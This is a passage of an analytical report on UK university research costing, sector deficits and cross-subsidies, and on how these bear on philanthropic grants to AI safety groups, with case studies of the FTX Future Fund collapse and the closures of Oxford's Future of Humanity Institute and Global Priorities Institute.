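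The university pays the lead academic with or without the grant. If the project uses time the academic would have spent on research anyway, that time costs the university nothing extra. If the department hires someone to take over the academic's teaching, the cost could be as high as the £22,000 in the budget.

Most of the overhead is for central services. At Cambridge's rates, the project's overhead would include about £129,000 of indirect costs and £16,000 for estates. The university has to recruit the postdoc, perhaps arrange a visa, check the foundation's terms and report to the foundation, but it doesn't need to buy more journals or hire another finance director for one postdoc.

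The overhead also includes the margin for investment, which the university may never spend. Andrew Connolly, writing as chief financial officer of the University of Exeter, complains that because TRAC treats this margin as a cost, he has to tell academics that last year's surplus was really a deficit. He would use "cost" only for what appears in the accounts and discuss the margin separately. The margin is 7.3 percent of full economic cost across all universities' activities. At that rate, it would account for about £20,000 of the £94,000 shortfall on the basic project.

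Suppose the university has a spare desk, the academic's teaching does not change, and recruitment and administration cost an extra £10,000 (an invented figure). The university would end the project with £28,000 more than if it had refused the foundation's grant. The same project on a UKRI grant would leave it with £68,000 more.

This calculation leaves out that adding a researcher can reduce the overhead the university receives on other grants. In the earlier example, the university has £100 million of research overhead and 2,000 researchers. Suppose UKRI grants pay for 600 of them. Adding one researcher without increasing total overhead lowers the overhead rate by about £25 per researcher. Once the new rate applies to all 600, UKRI pays the university about £12,000 a year less, which is more than the £8,000 a year of overhead from the foundation. In practice the loss would come later, because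 existing grants keep their old rates, and would be smaller, because adding a researcher shifts some shared costs from teaching to research.

If a university has no spare desks, it has to rent or refit an office, which can cost more than the average in its estates rate. It may also have to turn down another project. If only one desk is left, giving it to the foundation's postdoc instead of one on an identical UKRI project would cost the university £40,000.

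That comparison assumes the UKRI grant is certain. If the group is still waiting for UKRI's decision, the university is choosing between £28,000 now and a chance of £68,000. On money alone, it should keep the desk free for the UKRI grant only if the chance of winning is better than about 41 percent. Even a crowded university may therefore be better off taking the foundation's offer.

Central services grow in steps. A personnel office can handle one more postdoc without hiring anyone, but not a hundred. If a university accepts a hundred projects like the basic one and has to hire administrators and lease a building, the additional cost might rise from £10,000 to £60,000 a project (again an invented figure). Each grant provides only £38,000 to cover that, so the university would lose £22,000 a project, or £2.2 million in all.

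A finance office that approved the hundred grants one at a time could have been right to expect each early grant to bring in money, because the calculation for a single grant would not include the building and the new staff until the university had run out of room. Full economic cost is a poor guide to whether to accept one more postdoc next month, because refusing the postdoc would save very little of the overhead. It is more useful for planning over five or ten years, when a university can change the size of its buildings and central services.

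AI safety groups are mostly small, so the additional cost is usually the better measure for their grants. A new centre with 20 postdocs, funded by a foundation, would be an exception. At 10 percent of direct costs, 20 projects like the basic one would bring in £320,000 of overhead over two years, against a calculated £2.2 million. The university would probably need another floor of offices and an administrator for the centre, and could reasonably ask the foundation to pay for both as direct costs, since it would need neither without the centre.

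## University deficits and the cross-subsidy for research

Universities in England and Northern Ireland had an accounts surplus of £1,370 million in 2024-25, but their income fell £2,146 million short of their full economic costs, according to the Office for Students, England's higher education regulator. Whether a university in deficit can afford to subsidise an AI safety project depends partly on whether the deficit is in its accounts or measured against full economic cost.

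### Two kinds of deficit

A university has an accounts deficit when its reported spending for the year exceeds its reported income, and a full-cost deficit when its income falls short of full economic cost. A university with a full-cost deficit can still pay its staff and suppliers, but if the margin for investment included in full economic cost is about right, it cannot also keep its buildings and equipment in good condition for long.

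Accounts can also mislead, because some entries involve no cash. In 2023-24 English institutions reported £46.9 billion of income and £38.9 billion of spending, an apparent surplus of £8 billion. But institutions in the Universities Superannuation Scheme, the main pension scheme for older universities, had taken £7.2 billion off their recorded costs because the scheme's finances had improved. Without that adjustment the surplus was £0.8 billion, according to the Office for Students' *Financial sustainability of higher education providers in England 2026* (2026), which covers 279 institutions, many of them small. The regulator leaves out pension adjustments and investment gains when it counts institutions in deficit.

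Gifts and capital grants also distort the accounts. A university usually records a new endowment or building grant in the year it receives the money, but may spend it over many years. These and similar items brought in £975 million in 2024-25. Without them, the surplus would have been less than 1 percent of income.

| Measure, 2024-25 | Surplus or deficit |
|---|---|
| Accounts surplus | £1,370 million |
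| Accounts surplus without new endowments, donations, capital grants and similar items | £395 million |
| Full-cost deficit | −£2,146 million |

There is evidence, separate from the full-cost deficit, that universities are putting off investment. Capital spending fell by 7.9 percent in 2024-25, to £4.0 billion. Institutions estimate that bringing their buildings and equipment up to good condition would cost about £8.9 billion, and their forecasts include less than half of that. These figures suggest that some of the £2,146 million deficit reflects necessary work that universities have not done. They do not confirm that the deficit is the right size, and it remains open to the objection that the margin measures what universities earn instead of what they need.

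### How teaching pays for research

A cross-subsidy is a surplus from one activity that covers losses on another. The Office for Students divides universities' income and full economic cost among five activities.

| Activity, 2024-25 (£ million) | Income | Full economic cost | Surplus or deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly funded teaching, mostly of home students | 14,492 | 16,163 | −1,670 |
| Other teaching, mostly of overseas students | 11,167 | 7,597 | 3,570 |
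| Research | 10,944 | 16,433 | −5,489 |
| Student halls, catering, consultancy and other trading | 7,404 | 7,762 | −358 |
| Investments, donations and other non-commercial income | 2,030 | 229 | 1,801 |
| **Total** | **46,038** | **48,184** | **−2,146** |

Overseas students' fees therefore contribute a great deal to British research, but they also help to pay for teaching British undergraduates. If universities put the whole £3,570 million towards research, it would cover 65 percent of the shortfall. If they first made up the loss on home students, the remaining £1,900 million would cover 35 percent. Neither percentage is correct, because universities pool the money.

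Universities cannot spend all of the £1,801 million from investments and donations, because part of it is a rise in the value of investments they have not sold.

Overseas students on taught postgraduate courses paid an average of about £21,000 in fees in 2024-25. Surplus made up 32 percent of the income from overseas and other non-publicly funded teaching, so if these courses are typical, each student contributed roughly £7,000. The basic two-year safety project in the earlier examples leaves the university to find £54,000 if UKRI pays for it, or £94,000 if a foundation pays and adds 10 percent for overhead. Covering the gap would take a year's surplus from about eight students for the UKRI project, or 14 for the foundation one.

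When a student doesn't enrol, however, the university loses more than £7,000, because it still has to pay for the lecturer, the lecture theatre and the library. In its modelling, the regulator assumes that a university saves only 20 percent of the fee it loses. On that assumption, each missing postgraduate costs the university about £17,000, so a modest fall in recruitment can remove a large part of the surplus.

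### Research that universities fund themselves

The largest shortfall in research is on work that no outside funder pays for. If a computer scientist spends every Friday on a paper about deception in language models without a grant, the university pays for that time.

| Research by source of funding, 2024-25 (£ million) | Full economic cost | Income | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities' own funds | 3,260 | 541 | 2,719 |
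| PhD training | 3,151 | 1,392 | 1,759 |
| Research councils | 3,644 | 2,544 | 1,100 |
| UK charities | 2,107 | 1,175 | 932 |
| Other government departments | 1,955 | 1,531 | 425 |
| Industry and overseas charities | 1,780 | 1,362 | 418 |
| European Union | 536 | 299 | 238 |
| **Total before QR** | **16,433** | **8,842** | **7,591** |
| QR and its Northern Ireland equivalent | | 2,102 | |
| **Total after QR** | **16,433** | **10,944** | **5,489** |

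The £2,719 million shortfall on self-funded research is about two and a half times the £1,100 million shortfall on research council work, so raising UKRI's 80 percent rate would leave most of the research deficit in place. But it is odd to call the larger figure a loss in the same sense as the shortfall on a grant, because a university that pays its own academics to do research has chosen to buy that research and has not undercharged anyone for it. Governments give universities QR, the block grant, partly for this purpose.

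The Office for Students counts QR as research income but sets no costs against it. If universities spent all of it on self-funded research, the shortfall there would fall to £617 million, but no QR would be left for the £4,872 million shortfall on other research. If they spread it evenly over every shortfall, it would cover about 28% of each. QR would then provide £15,000 of the £54,000 shortfall on the UKRI-funded safety project, and the university would need to find £39,000 from teaching or elsewhere.

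The split between self-funded and sponsored research depends largely on how academics report their time in surveys. If a lead academic works on a council grant but records the hours as their own research, the cost moves from the research councils' row to the universities' own. The total stays the same, so it is more reliable than the division between the rows.

Other government departments paid 78.3 percent of the cost of the research they funded, a higher share than the research councils paid. The Alignment Project's grants probably belong in this category, because they come from AISI. The category covers all of government, so its average is weak evidence of AISI's terms.

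A university short of money can cut self-funded research by giving academics more teaching, without announcing a cut or breaking a promise to any funder. Institutions expect the number of students per academic to rise by around 3 percent in 2025-26 and again in 2026-27, which suggests that many academics will have less time for research. This would have little effect on a safety researcher with a full-time fellowship, but a lecturer who wants to move into the field could find it much harder to get the preliminary results needed before applying for a first grant.

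### What changed after 2023

In September 2023 the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee warned of a "looming financial crisis". Its *Office for Students underperforming amid looming crisis in higher education* (2023) said that universities had become dangerously dependent on overseas and postgraduate fees to make up for rising costs and frozen fees for home undergraduates.

The government caps home undergraduate fees. Finance directors who met the regulator in February 2026 said the fees had been static for more than a decade and no longer covered the cost of teaching. The government now raises the cap with inflation, but that does not restore the value the fees have already lost. In 2024-25, staff costs rose by 4.1 percent. Income from home undergraduates rose by 3.2 percent, but their numbers rose by 2.4 percent, so universities received less than 1 percent more for each student.

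For most of the past decade universities filled the gap by recruiting abroad, and the number of overseas students in England grew by more than half between 2015-16 and 2024-25. But the number on the most important courses, taught postgraduate ones (usually master's degrees), fell by 15.6 percent in 2024-25, and fee income from these students fell from £5.5 billion to £5.0 billion. The number of Nigerian students at all levels fell by almost a third in a year.

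Even so, the cross-subsidy grew. Teaching overseas and other non-publicly funded students produced a surplus of £3,570 million in 2024-25, up from £3,282 million the year before. Fees from overseas undergraduates rose by 8.9 percent, mostly because each student paid more, and total overseas fee income rose slightly. The cost of this teaching fell slightly, partly because of the new way of sharing out the margin. The largest of the surpluses used to subsidise research was therefore still growing up to the summer of 2025, although the argument that universities now steer researchers away from foundation grants depends on those surpluses having shrunk. The cost of research and almost everything else was growing too.

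Pensions have become cheaper for the older universities in the Universities Superannuation Scheme, which now contribute 14.5 percent of salary. Newer universities mostly use the Teachers' Pension Scheme for their academics, and their contribution rate rose by five percentage points to 28.6 percent in April 2024. For an academic on £50,000, the employer contributes about £7,250 in the first scheme and £14,300 in the second. The best-known AI safety groups are at older universities, so rising pension costs are a poor explanation for any financial pressure on those groups.

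The same finance directors also complained about energy, national insurance, computer systems and old buildings. Some said they had already made most of the savings they could. From 2028 the government will charge universities a levy of £925 for each overseas student, which the regulator expects to cost them £570 million in the first year.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Several gloomy headlines about university finances come from models that assume universities do nothing in response. In November 2024 The Independent reported the regulator's warning that up to 72 percent of institutions could be in deficit by 2025-26. The Russell Group, which represents 24 large research universities, pointed out in its response, *New OfS report on financial sustainability of universities* (2024), that its members were already making savings that the model left out.

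| Forecast published | Year | Basis | Institutions in deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 2025-26 | Regulator's model | Up to 72% |
| May 2025 | 2024-25 | Institutions' own forecasts | 44.2%, as later revised |
| November 2025 | 2025-26 | Regulator's model | About 45% |
| May 2026 | 2025-26 | Institutions' own forecasts | 42.7% |

In 2024-25, 100 institutions (35.8 percent) ran a deficit, far fewer than forecast, even though institutions recruited 8.6 percent fewer home students and 9.0 percent fewer overseas students than they had expected. They probably avoided more deficits by cutting costs as the year went on.

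Institutions first forecast that 96 of them would be in deficit in 2025-26. According to The PIE News' *Nearly half of English unis face deficits as levy looms large* (2025), the regulator's model raised that to 124 after the autumn's recruitment, with £437.8 million less fee income than forecast. Institutions later raised their forecast to 119. Most English universities' audited accounts for 2025-26 are due with the regulator in early January 2027, so nobody yet knows whether the year again turned out better than universities forecast.

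Longer-term forecasts, by contrast, have been too optimistic. In each annual return since 2020, institutions have forecast a surplus of between 4.0 and 4.4 percent of income in the final year, and each time the recovery has moved further away. They now forecast a surplus of 1.1 percent for 2025-26. The surplus for 2024-25 was only about a third of their first forecast for that year. University boards should consider this record when deciding whether to approve a new research centre on the basis of forecast income for 2029.

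The regulator's latest update, published on 3 December 2026, suggests that recovery will not begin in 2026-27 either. Overseas recruitment is down by 15 percent, according to This Day's *UK Varsities Face £1.4bn Funding Shortfall As Foreign Student Enrolment Falls* (2026). Universities issue confirmations to students who need a visa, and *OfS sees risks to sector financial stability* (2026), from the higher education policy website Wonkhe, reports that they issued 18.9 percent fewer to postgraduates, though they had forecast 2.5 percent more postgraduate entrants. The real fall may be larger, since some students with a confirmation never arrive.

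Universities now expect £1.4 billion less income in 2026-27 than they forecast in their last annual return, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *English universities struggle with foreign student dropoff*. They had also forecast a surplus of £1.3 billion for that year. If all the missing income is fees and universities save 20 percent of that amount on teaching, the surplus falls to about £0.2 billion. Further cuts could raise it again, as cuts seem to have done in 2024-25, but the fall in overseas recruitment is about twice as large this time.

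### Which universities are worsening

The regulator sorts institutions into seven groups by size and type. The four groups in the table include most of the institutions that people would ordinarily call universities.

| Group | Institutions | Surplus, 2024-25 | As share of income | Change in overseas fee income | Days of spending held in cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger research-intensive | 24 | £542 million | 2.3% | +5.3% | 135 |
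| Larger teaching-intensive | 15 | −£88 million | −1.7% | −5.4% | 143 |
| Medium | 44 | £42 million | 0.4% | −7.0% | 111 |
| Smaller | 48 | £139 million | 4.1% | −6.2% | 104 |

Surpluses at the larger research-intensive universities fell in 2024-25, and the larger teaching-intensive universities went further into deficit. Medium and smaller institutions improved as groups, but nearly half in each group did worse than the year before. Medium institutions expected to fall into deficit as a group in 2025-26.

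Recruitment this autumn has widened the gap between large research universities and the rest. The larger teaching-intensive universities have issued 37.2 percent fewer confirmations of acceptance to overseas postgraduates, although they had expected recruitment of these students to hold steady. The research-intensive group also missed its target for overseas postgraduates, but it issued 6.7 percent more confirmations to overseas undergraduates, about double the growth it had forecast.

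Research-intensive universities have also taken home students from other universities. They had told the regulator to expect 2.5 percent fewer home undergraduates but admitted 4.3 percent more, according to Wonkhe's *What does OfS think students are for?* (2026). Every other group of universities admitted fewer than forecast, and the national total was flat. The extra students bring in cash quickly, because a lecture for 220 people costs little more than one for 200. Over time they are a poor substitute for overseas postgraduates, because universities recover less than 90 percent of the full cost of teaching home students, which leaves nothing for research.

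### Universities with AI safety groups

The regulator does not publish individual universities' forecasts, but Oxford, Cambridge, Imperial and King's College London almost certainly belong to the larger research-intensive group. Finances vary widely within that group. In 2024-25, a quarter of its members had deficits of at least 1.1 percent of income, while another quarter had surpluses of at least 4.3 percent. At a hypothetical university with an income of £1 billion, those percentages would mean a deficit of £11 million or a surplus of £43 million. Two AI safety teams doing similar work could easily be at universities with such different finances.

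The group has £8.0 billion in cash. Its borrowing and similar commitments total £7.7 billion, almost a third of its income and a higher proportion than in any other group. It is also cutting staff and reorganising. Its restructuring costs, often redundancy payments, rose from about £5 million in 2023-24 to about £43 million in 2024-25, and it forecast £75 million for 2025-26. These costs were still falling at the larger teaching-intensive universities. A university with cash reserves can pay for redundancies before it has to make them, so restructuring does not prove that it is in distress.

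The large research universities' plans depend heavily on overseas students. They expected to account for more than half of the growth in English universities' overseas fee income between 2024-25 and 2028-29. But in 2024-25 they recruited 9,300 fewer overseas postgraduates than forecast, a shortfall of 11.7 percent, and they cut their forecast for the next year by 13 percent. The shortfall would cost them about £158 million a year, or 29 percent of their surplus, assuming a loss of roughly £17,000 per student after savings on teaching.

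The group's surplus averages about £23 million per university. The UKRI-funded safety project would leave its university with £27,000 a year to cover, roughly 0.1 percent of that surplus, so a typical member of the group could afford the shortfall on a few more safety projects. University finances could still affect a safety group if a finance office applied one rule to every grant, or if a department froze hiring.

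The English regulator, the Office for Students, does not report on Edinburgh or Glasgow, whose researchers have won AISI grants, but it does publish costing totals for the whole United Kingdom. Subtracting the figures for England and Northern Ireland leaves 22 institutions in Scotland and Wales. Together they had an accounts surplus of £37 million on an income of £6.6 billion, or 0.6 percent, compared with 3.0 percent in England and Northern Ireland. Their research fell about £810 million short of its full cost, and their teaching of overseas and other non-publicly funded students made a surplus of about £554 million. On average, Scottish and Welsh universities therefore had less room to absorb a bad year for recruitment, although a few large losses could account for much of the difference, and Edinburgh's own position may be better or worse than the average.

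### Is it a crisis?

Wonkhe's *Are financial sustainability and student protection compatible?* (2026) notes that the House of Commons Education Committee put "Threat of Insolvency" in the title of a report in May 2026. The phrase is fair for some institutions. In 2025-26, 57 institutions expected to complete a third consecutive year in deficit, and 28 expected a third year with cash below 10 percent of annual spending, or about five weeks' worth. The regulator now has "acute" financial concerns, its second most serious category, about 15 universities, and "actual" concerns about another 58 universities and colleges.

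An institution becomes insolvent when it cannot pay its bills, so cash is a better guide to immediate danger than either kind of deficit. In November 2025 the regulator projected that one in six institutions would have less than 30 days' worth of cash in 2025-26, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Radical’ action needed as half of providers still face deficits* (2025). The average institution had 124 days' worth at the end of 2024-25, and nearly two-thirds of institutions had no accounts deficit that year. "Crisis" was therefore the wrong word for English universities as a whole in 2024-25, and it still does not fit the large research universities as a group well. It may fit many teaching universities in 2026-27 if their overseas postgraduates do not return.

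Universities have not recovered the full cost of their research in any year since at least 2010-11, so "crisis" makes the research deficit sound more sudden than it is. They recovered 77.8 percent in 2010-11, the highest rate in that period, and 66.6 percent in 2024-25. Universities tolerated the widening gap while overseas recruitment was growing. They did so again in 2024-25, when the research shortfall grew by £61 million and the surplus from overseas and other non-publicly funded teaching grew by £288 million. A 15 percent fall in overseas recruitment makes it unlikely that they can do the same in 2026-27.

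## How universities decide on philanthropic grants, and whether safety groups hold back

A foundation usually signs its grant agreement with the university, so an academic who wants the money needs the university's consent. If a safety group has no foundation grants, its leader may not want them or the university may refuse to take them, and an outsider can't tell which from the group's list of funders.

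### Who decides

Before a university can decide on a grant, an academic must decide whether to apply for it. If they don't, the research office may never know that the university missed a grant.

The head of department has to agree to the academic's time, the desk space and often a plan for covering the shortfall. The research office then checks the budget and the foundation's terms. Universities differ in who does the costing. At Reading a central team does all of it, according to the University of Reading's *Introduction to full economic costing*. Imperial gives the job to its faculties, which can also have their own pricing rules if these fit the college's policy, according to Imperial College London's *Costing and Pricing of Externally Funded Research* (2022). Imperial staff need internal authorisation before they propose a price to a funder.

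Donations can instead go through the development office, which handles fundraising. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes how Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, learned that the technology entrepreneur James Martin planned to fund research there about the future. Bostrom made his case to the development office. In 2005 Martin gave the university more than £70 million, and a small part of it paid for Bostrom's new Future of Humanity Institute (FHI).

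Large or sensitive donations usually also go to a gift committee, which asks where the donor's money came from, what the donor expects in return and whether the connection could embarrass the university. Overhead matters less at this stage, so a committee might reject a disreputable donor who offers to pay every cost and approve a respectable one who pays no overhead. These checks can miss problems that have not yet come to light. For example, a committee looking into Sam Bankman-Fried in the spring of 2022, before his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, would have found a celebrated young billionaire.

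### What pricing policies allow

Imperial College London's policy, which took effect in January 2022 and was due for review in October 2024, sets no minimum recovery rate for charity-funded research. Imperial tells staff to recover the full economic cost wherever possible, but accepts that some funders fix what they pay, and expects that charities will usually pay only directly incurred costs. For the basic two-year safety project in the earlier examples, those costs are £138,000 out of £270,000. A foundation that adds 10 percent to all the direct costs pays £176,000, which is more than Imperial usually expects from a charity.

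Imperial College London normally requires a justification and special authorisation for projects that recover less than full cost. Its policy exempts projects whose funders set their own pricing rules, such as research councils and charities, and a foundation that publishes a 10 percent limit on overhead would probably qualify. Imperial also forbids staff to depart from those funders' rules, so an academic can't ask for less overhead than the foundation allows in order to please it.

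Imperial treats companies more strictly, which affects safety groups seeking money from AI developers. If a company pays less than full cost, the head of department has to approve a strong justification before the proposal goes in. Acceptable reasons include the research's strategic importance, its likely contribution to Imperial's prestige, and substantial sponsorship of PhD students.

The policy also lists what a department can do about a shortfall. The list comes under the heading of commercial research, but its wording would fit any funding below full cost. After consulting the lead academic, the department must do one of the following:

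1. Accept the cross-subsidy and record where the money will come from.
2. Reduce the project, if the price is fixed.
3. Accept the funding as a promotional offer that sets no precedent.
4. Accept it but discourage similar agreements in future.
5. Decline it.

In three of the five options, the university takes the money on the funder's terms. Reducing the project works less well with a foundation that pays a percentage for overhead. If the department halves the safety project, the foundation halves its payment. The shortfall drops from £94,000 to £47,000, but the university still recovers only 65 percent of the cost.

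Some shortfalls fall on the department or faculty even when the university is willing to accept the grant. Imperial will not cover a gap centrally if the budget left out pay rises or if the funder limited its allowance for inflation. If the postdoc's pay rises by 3 percent in the second year and the grant does not, the department or faculty has to find £1,650. A head of department may worry more about that bill than about the £94,000, much of which is not an actual bill.

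University of Reading policy sets a minimum price for each type of sponsor. An American foundation would probably find a minimum for charities easier to meet than a single minimum for all funders, since many British charities pay no overhead.

Neither policy suggests that universities automatically refuse grants with low overhead. Both allow a finance director to become stricter when money is short, and a published policy may not show this.

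### What the 2025 surveys found

*Research at risk*, a Universities UK report, gives the results of two surveys from the spring of 2025 about the effects of financial pressure. Universities UK, which represents most British universities, surveyed its members, and 60 replied, mostly through their finance directors. The Association of Research Managers and Administrators (ARMA) surveyed its own members and received 86 responses, typically from senior research managers, a few of whom may work at research organisations other than universities.

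| Finding | Survey | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing not to bid for some funding opportunities | ARMA | 35% | 48% |
| Restricting applications for certain types of funding | ARMA | 29% | 41% |
| Had cut some academic research in the past three years | Universities UK | 14% | 19% |
| Would consider cutting academic research in future | Universities UK | 34% | 79% |

When ARMA asked respondents which types of funding their institutions were restricting, they named charitable funders most often (55 percent), followed by fellowships (32 percent). The 55 percent is probably a share of those who reported a restriction, because only 41 percent of the whole sample reported any. If so, about 19 of the 86 respondents, a little under a quarter, work at institutions that restrict applications to charities.

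Universities UK says the main reasons for these restrictions are low cost recovery and conditions that universities find hard to support. One respondent named schemes that expect matched funding or a permanent post for the researcher. This is the best evidence that overhead affects which grants British universities apply for. It also suggests that the reluctance extends to public money, since UKRI and other publicly funded bodies award many fellowships.

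The survey's 86 respondents chose to take part, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Two managers at the same university could both have answered. "Restricting" applications might mean banning them, or holding an internal competition and submitting only two. Universities UK was also arguing for more government funding when it published the results, shortly before ministers settled research budgets.

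The share of universities that would consider cutting academic research more than doubled in a year, while the share that had cut it rose by five percentage points. The second figure is the better guide to what universities were doing, because considering a cut does not commit a university to making one.

Neither survey separates AI safety from other subjects. Most charity money in British universities pays for medical research. A university that limits applications to a charity that pays no overhead might still welcome a larger grant from Schmidt Sciences. No study appears to measure how often AI safety groups avoid or turn down philanthropic grants.

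In the ARMA survey, 45 percent of respondents said their institutions were updating their policies on overheads and contributions to projects, so the rules at Imperial and Reading may not stay typical. In the Universities UK survey, 26 percent had reduced support for grant applications. With less help, a small safety group might prefer a foundation with a short application form to a research council with a long one.

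### The argument for caution

The claim that deficits make safety groups cautious about philanthropy rests on five premises, and the evidence for them gets weaker down the list.

1. Universities that are short of money try to limit the shortfalls on their research. The ARMA survey supports this, and so does common sense.
2. A foundation grant leaves a larger shortfall than a public one. This is true of a project that mostly pays salaries, if the public grant comes from UKRI, but heavy spending on computing or charity support funding can reverse it.
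3. Universities act on that difference when they choose between grants. Some do, according to the ARMA survey. But a university often has no UKRI grant to choose instead. The choice is then between the foundation's postdoc and no postdoc, and one more postdoc may cost the university less than the foundation pays.
4. They do so with AI safety grants in particular. The surveys contain no evidence on this. Many of the best-known safety groups are at large research universities, which had a surplus between them in 2024-25.
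5. Safety researchers therefore hold back from applying. No survey or case supports this premise, and a researcher might equally keep applying until somebody says no.

The last premise also seems inconsistent with researchers' own interests. A grant from either UKRI or a foundation covers the postdoc, computing and travel, and the university bears any shortfall. A researcher who cares only about the project has little reason to mind low overhead unless the department penalises the group for it, perhaps by refusing a desk or a lighter teaching load next time.

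If universities were reluctant to accept philanthropic grants, their research offices would have records of blocked proposals and declined awards. If safety groups were reluctant to apply, foundations would receive few British applications, even from universities that welcomed the money. Foundations and universities could publish these figures, which would reveal more about who is reluctant than any further study of overhead rates.

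### When the donor fails

Researchers can have good reasons to be wary even of a donor that pays all overheads, and FTX gave British academics the clearest one. Its philanthropic arm launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022 to support work on humanity's long-term prospects. By June the fund had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) reports that at least 20 researchers at leading universities, including Cambridge, received more than $100,000 each.

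FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The fund's staff resigned the same day and warned that it was unlikely to honour its commitments. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

Korbinian Kettnaker had begun a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge a month earlier. The Future Fund had awarded him $158,000 towards fees of about £27,000 a year and a stipend of £18,000, but had not yet paid. His college gave him until the end of January to find other funding. He couldn't, and he left on 1 February after asking to put his place on hold.

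Researchers who had already received their money risked having to return it. Under American bankruptcy law, a court can order the return of payments made in the 90 days before a company files, which in this case meant since the middle of August. FTX had up to two years to make such claims. A lawyer told Howcroft that about a dozen people with grants of $100,000 to $2 million had contacted him. None of the recipients he had spoken to had received a formal demand by April 2023, but one American student was already trying to give back more than $150,000.

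A higher overhead rate would not have protected anyone, because a university that had persuaded FTX to promise the full economic cost would have lost more promised money. Groups are better protected if they receive the whole grant before hiring anyone, keep a reserve and have more than one funder. A small group can do little about the first two without its university's help.

The collapse also harmed people who had lost no money. FHI staff had been travelling to the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried was planning his philanthropy. Ough writes that Bankman-Fried's deceit damaged the reputations of FHI and the wider effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good it can with money and time. Elon Musk had also given money to FHI, and his enthusiasm became another risk to its reputation. A group can't easily undo its association with a donor, even after spending the grant.

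### Independence and dependence on one donor

Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that large unrestricted grants eventually freed FHI to do the research it thought most important, although academics sometimes fear that a donor will influence what they study. In its early years, when FHI had only three salaried researchers besides its director, its staff did some less relevant work to pay the bills and to suit the academics around them. Later they took on a project about risk models for Amlin, a reinsurance company.

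Most of FHI's independence from journals and research councils came from one funder, Open Philanthropy, which gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. A group funded this way keeps its independence only as long as the foundation is willing to fund its work. If the foundation changes its priorities, there may be no other source of money on the same scale.

A university may have its own reasons to dislike a close relationship between a donor and a research group. FHI asked Open Philanthropy to urge Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this was badly received. Whatever its merits, a dean could reasonably see the request as a donor trying to change how the university governs one of its departments.

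Short contracts are a more ordinary worry. FHI typically hired people for two or three years and offered about 30 percent of them an extension. Sandberg defends this as the only way to take chances on unusual candidates at a university where it is almost impossible to dismiss anyone. The arrangement suited young researchers with other options better than researchers with mortgages.

Public funding can also end. The leaders of three neuroscience programmes are leaving Cambridge after the Medical Research Council, a part of UKRI, withdrew core support, according to Times Higher Education's *Cambridge ‘mishandling’ job losses after MRC funding changes* (2026). A safety group that turned down a foundation's grant because the money might run out would need to consider the same risk with a research council.

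### The Future of Humanity Institute

Oxford's treatment of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) is the most obvious case of a British university obstructing philanthropic funding for AI safety. FHI worked on AI safety and governance alongside pandemics, ethics and other long-term questions, and had about 40 staff at its peak. It belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, and Open Philanthropy's £13.3 million donation was the largest in the faculty's history at the time.

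The institute never spent a large part of that money. Sandberg says this was because the faculty had limited administrative capacity for hiring and later froze hiring altogether. The freeze began in 2020 and also covered fundraising. FHI's AI governance team left the university in 2021 and became an independent organisation. Other researchers left too, and FHI could not easily replace them. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

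FHI's staff had complained of slow administration for years. By their count, one small grant took 308 emails to reach the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. Another donor offered to fund an expansion of an FHI project that forecast the spread of Covid-19. The university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because the project needed to hire outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

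The faculty's chair declined to comment to Ough, but former FHI staff have given some of the faculty's side. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at FHI before he went to Cambridge, wrote that it constantly did itself serious harm by being uncooperative. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, criticised Bostrom in his 2021 resignation letter for putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg concedes that FHI put too little effort into university politics and several times misjudged how its messages would be received.

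Bostrom wrote a racist email in 1996, for which he apologised in January 2023. Oxford suspended and investigated him, then told him in August that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. Bostrom says he later asked whether the email had anything to do with the closure and the university told him it had not.

Bostrom says Oxford told him it lacked the operational bandwidth to manage the Future of Humanity Institute. Oxford has not contradicted him. In its public statement, which readers quoted in the LessWrong discussion *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, the university called the decision difficult and thanked the researchers. The institute blamed "administrative headwinds" within the faculty in its closing statement.

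According to these accounts, the faculty froze fundraising because it could not cope with the administration. None of them attributes the freeze or the closure to low cost recovery. One would also expect a freeze if the faculty thought each new grant lost money, but the dates fit the administrative explanation better, because the freeze came about three years before the recent squeeze on university finances.

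Overhead may still have played a part, since it helps to pay the people who process contracts and run recruitment. If Open Philanthropy's 10 percent limit applied to the £13.3 million, the grant would have included about £1.2 million for overhead, enough to employ several administrators for years. But a university usually earns overhead as it spends a grant. A faculty with too few administrators to hire researchers could not spend the grant, and so would not earn the overhead that might have paid for more administrators. Overhead could plausibly hold back a safety group in this way, but nobody involved has said that it happened.

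Whatever the cause, the reluctance came from the university. FHI wanted the grants, hired people to administer them and tried to find another home within Oxford, including in the physics faculty. This is evidence against the claim that safety groups hold back.

### The Global Priorities Institute and Cambridge

Oxford had a second institute with similar interests and funding, the Global Priorities Institute. Founded in 2018, it studied how to do the most good, mainly through philosophy and economics. Its researchers also wrote about the risks of AI and how to design agents that will let people shut them down. Ough noted in November 2024 that the institute had survived the same faculty's bureaucracy, perhaps because its work looked more like conventional academic research.

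The Global Priorities Institute closed eight months later, at the end of July 2025. Its closing notice gives no reason, so it is not evidence that university deficits, low overhead or a donor's change of mind caused the closure.

The institute readily accepted philanthropic money. Open Philanthropy recommended £2,065,000 for the institute's operating costs and later another £2,395,000 in two grants. The first sum went through the Effective Ventures Foundation, a charity outside the university, and Open Philanthropy split the second between that charity and Oxford. If an outside charity pays for some of an institute's staff and services, the university may have less to administer and a smaller shortfall to cover. Open Philanthropy does not say whether it routed the money this way for that reason.

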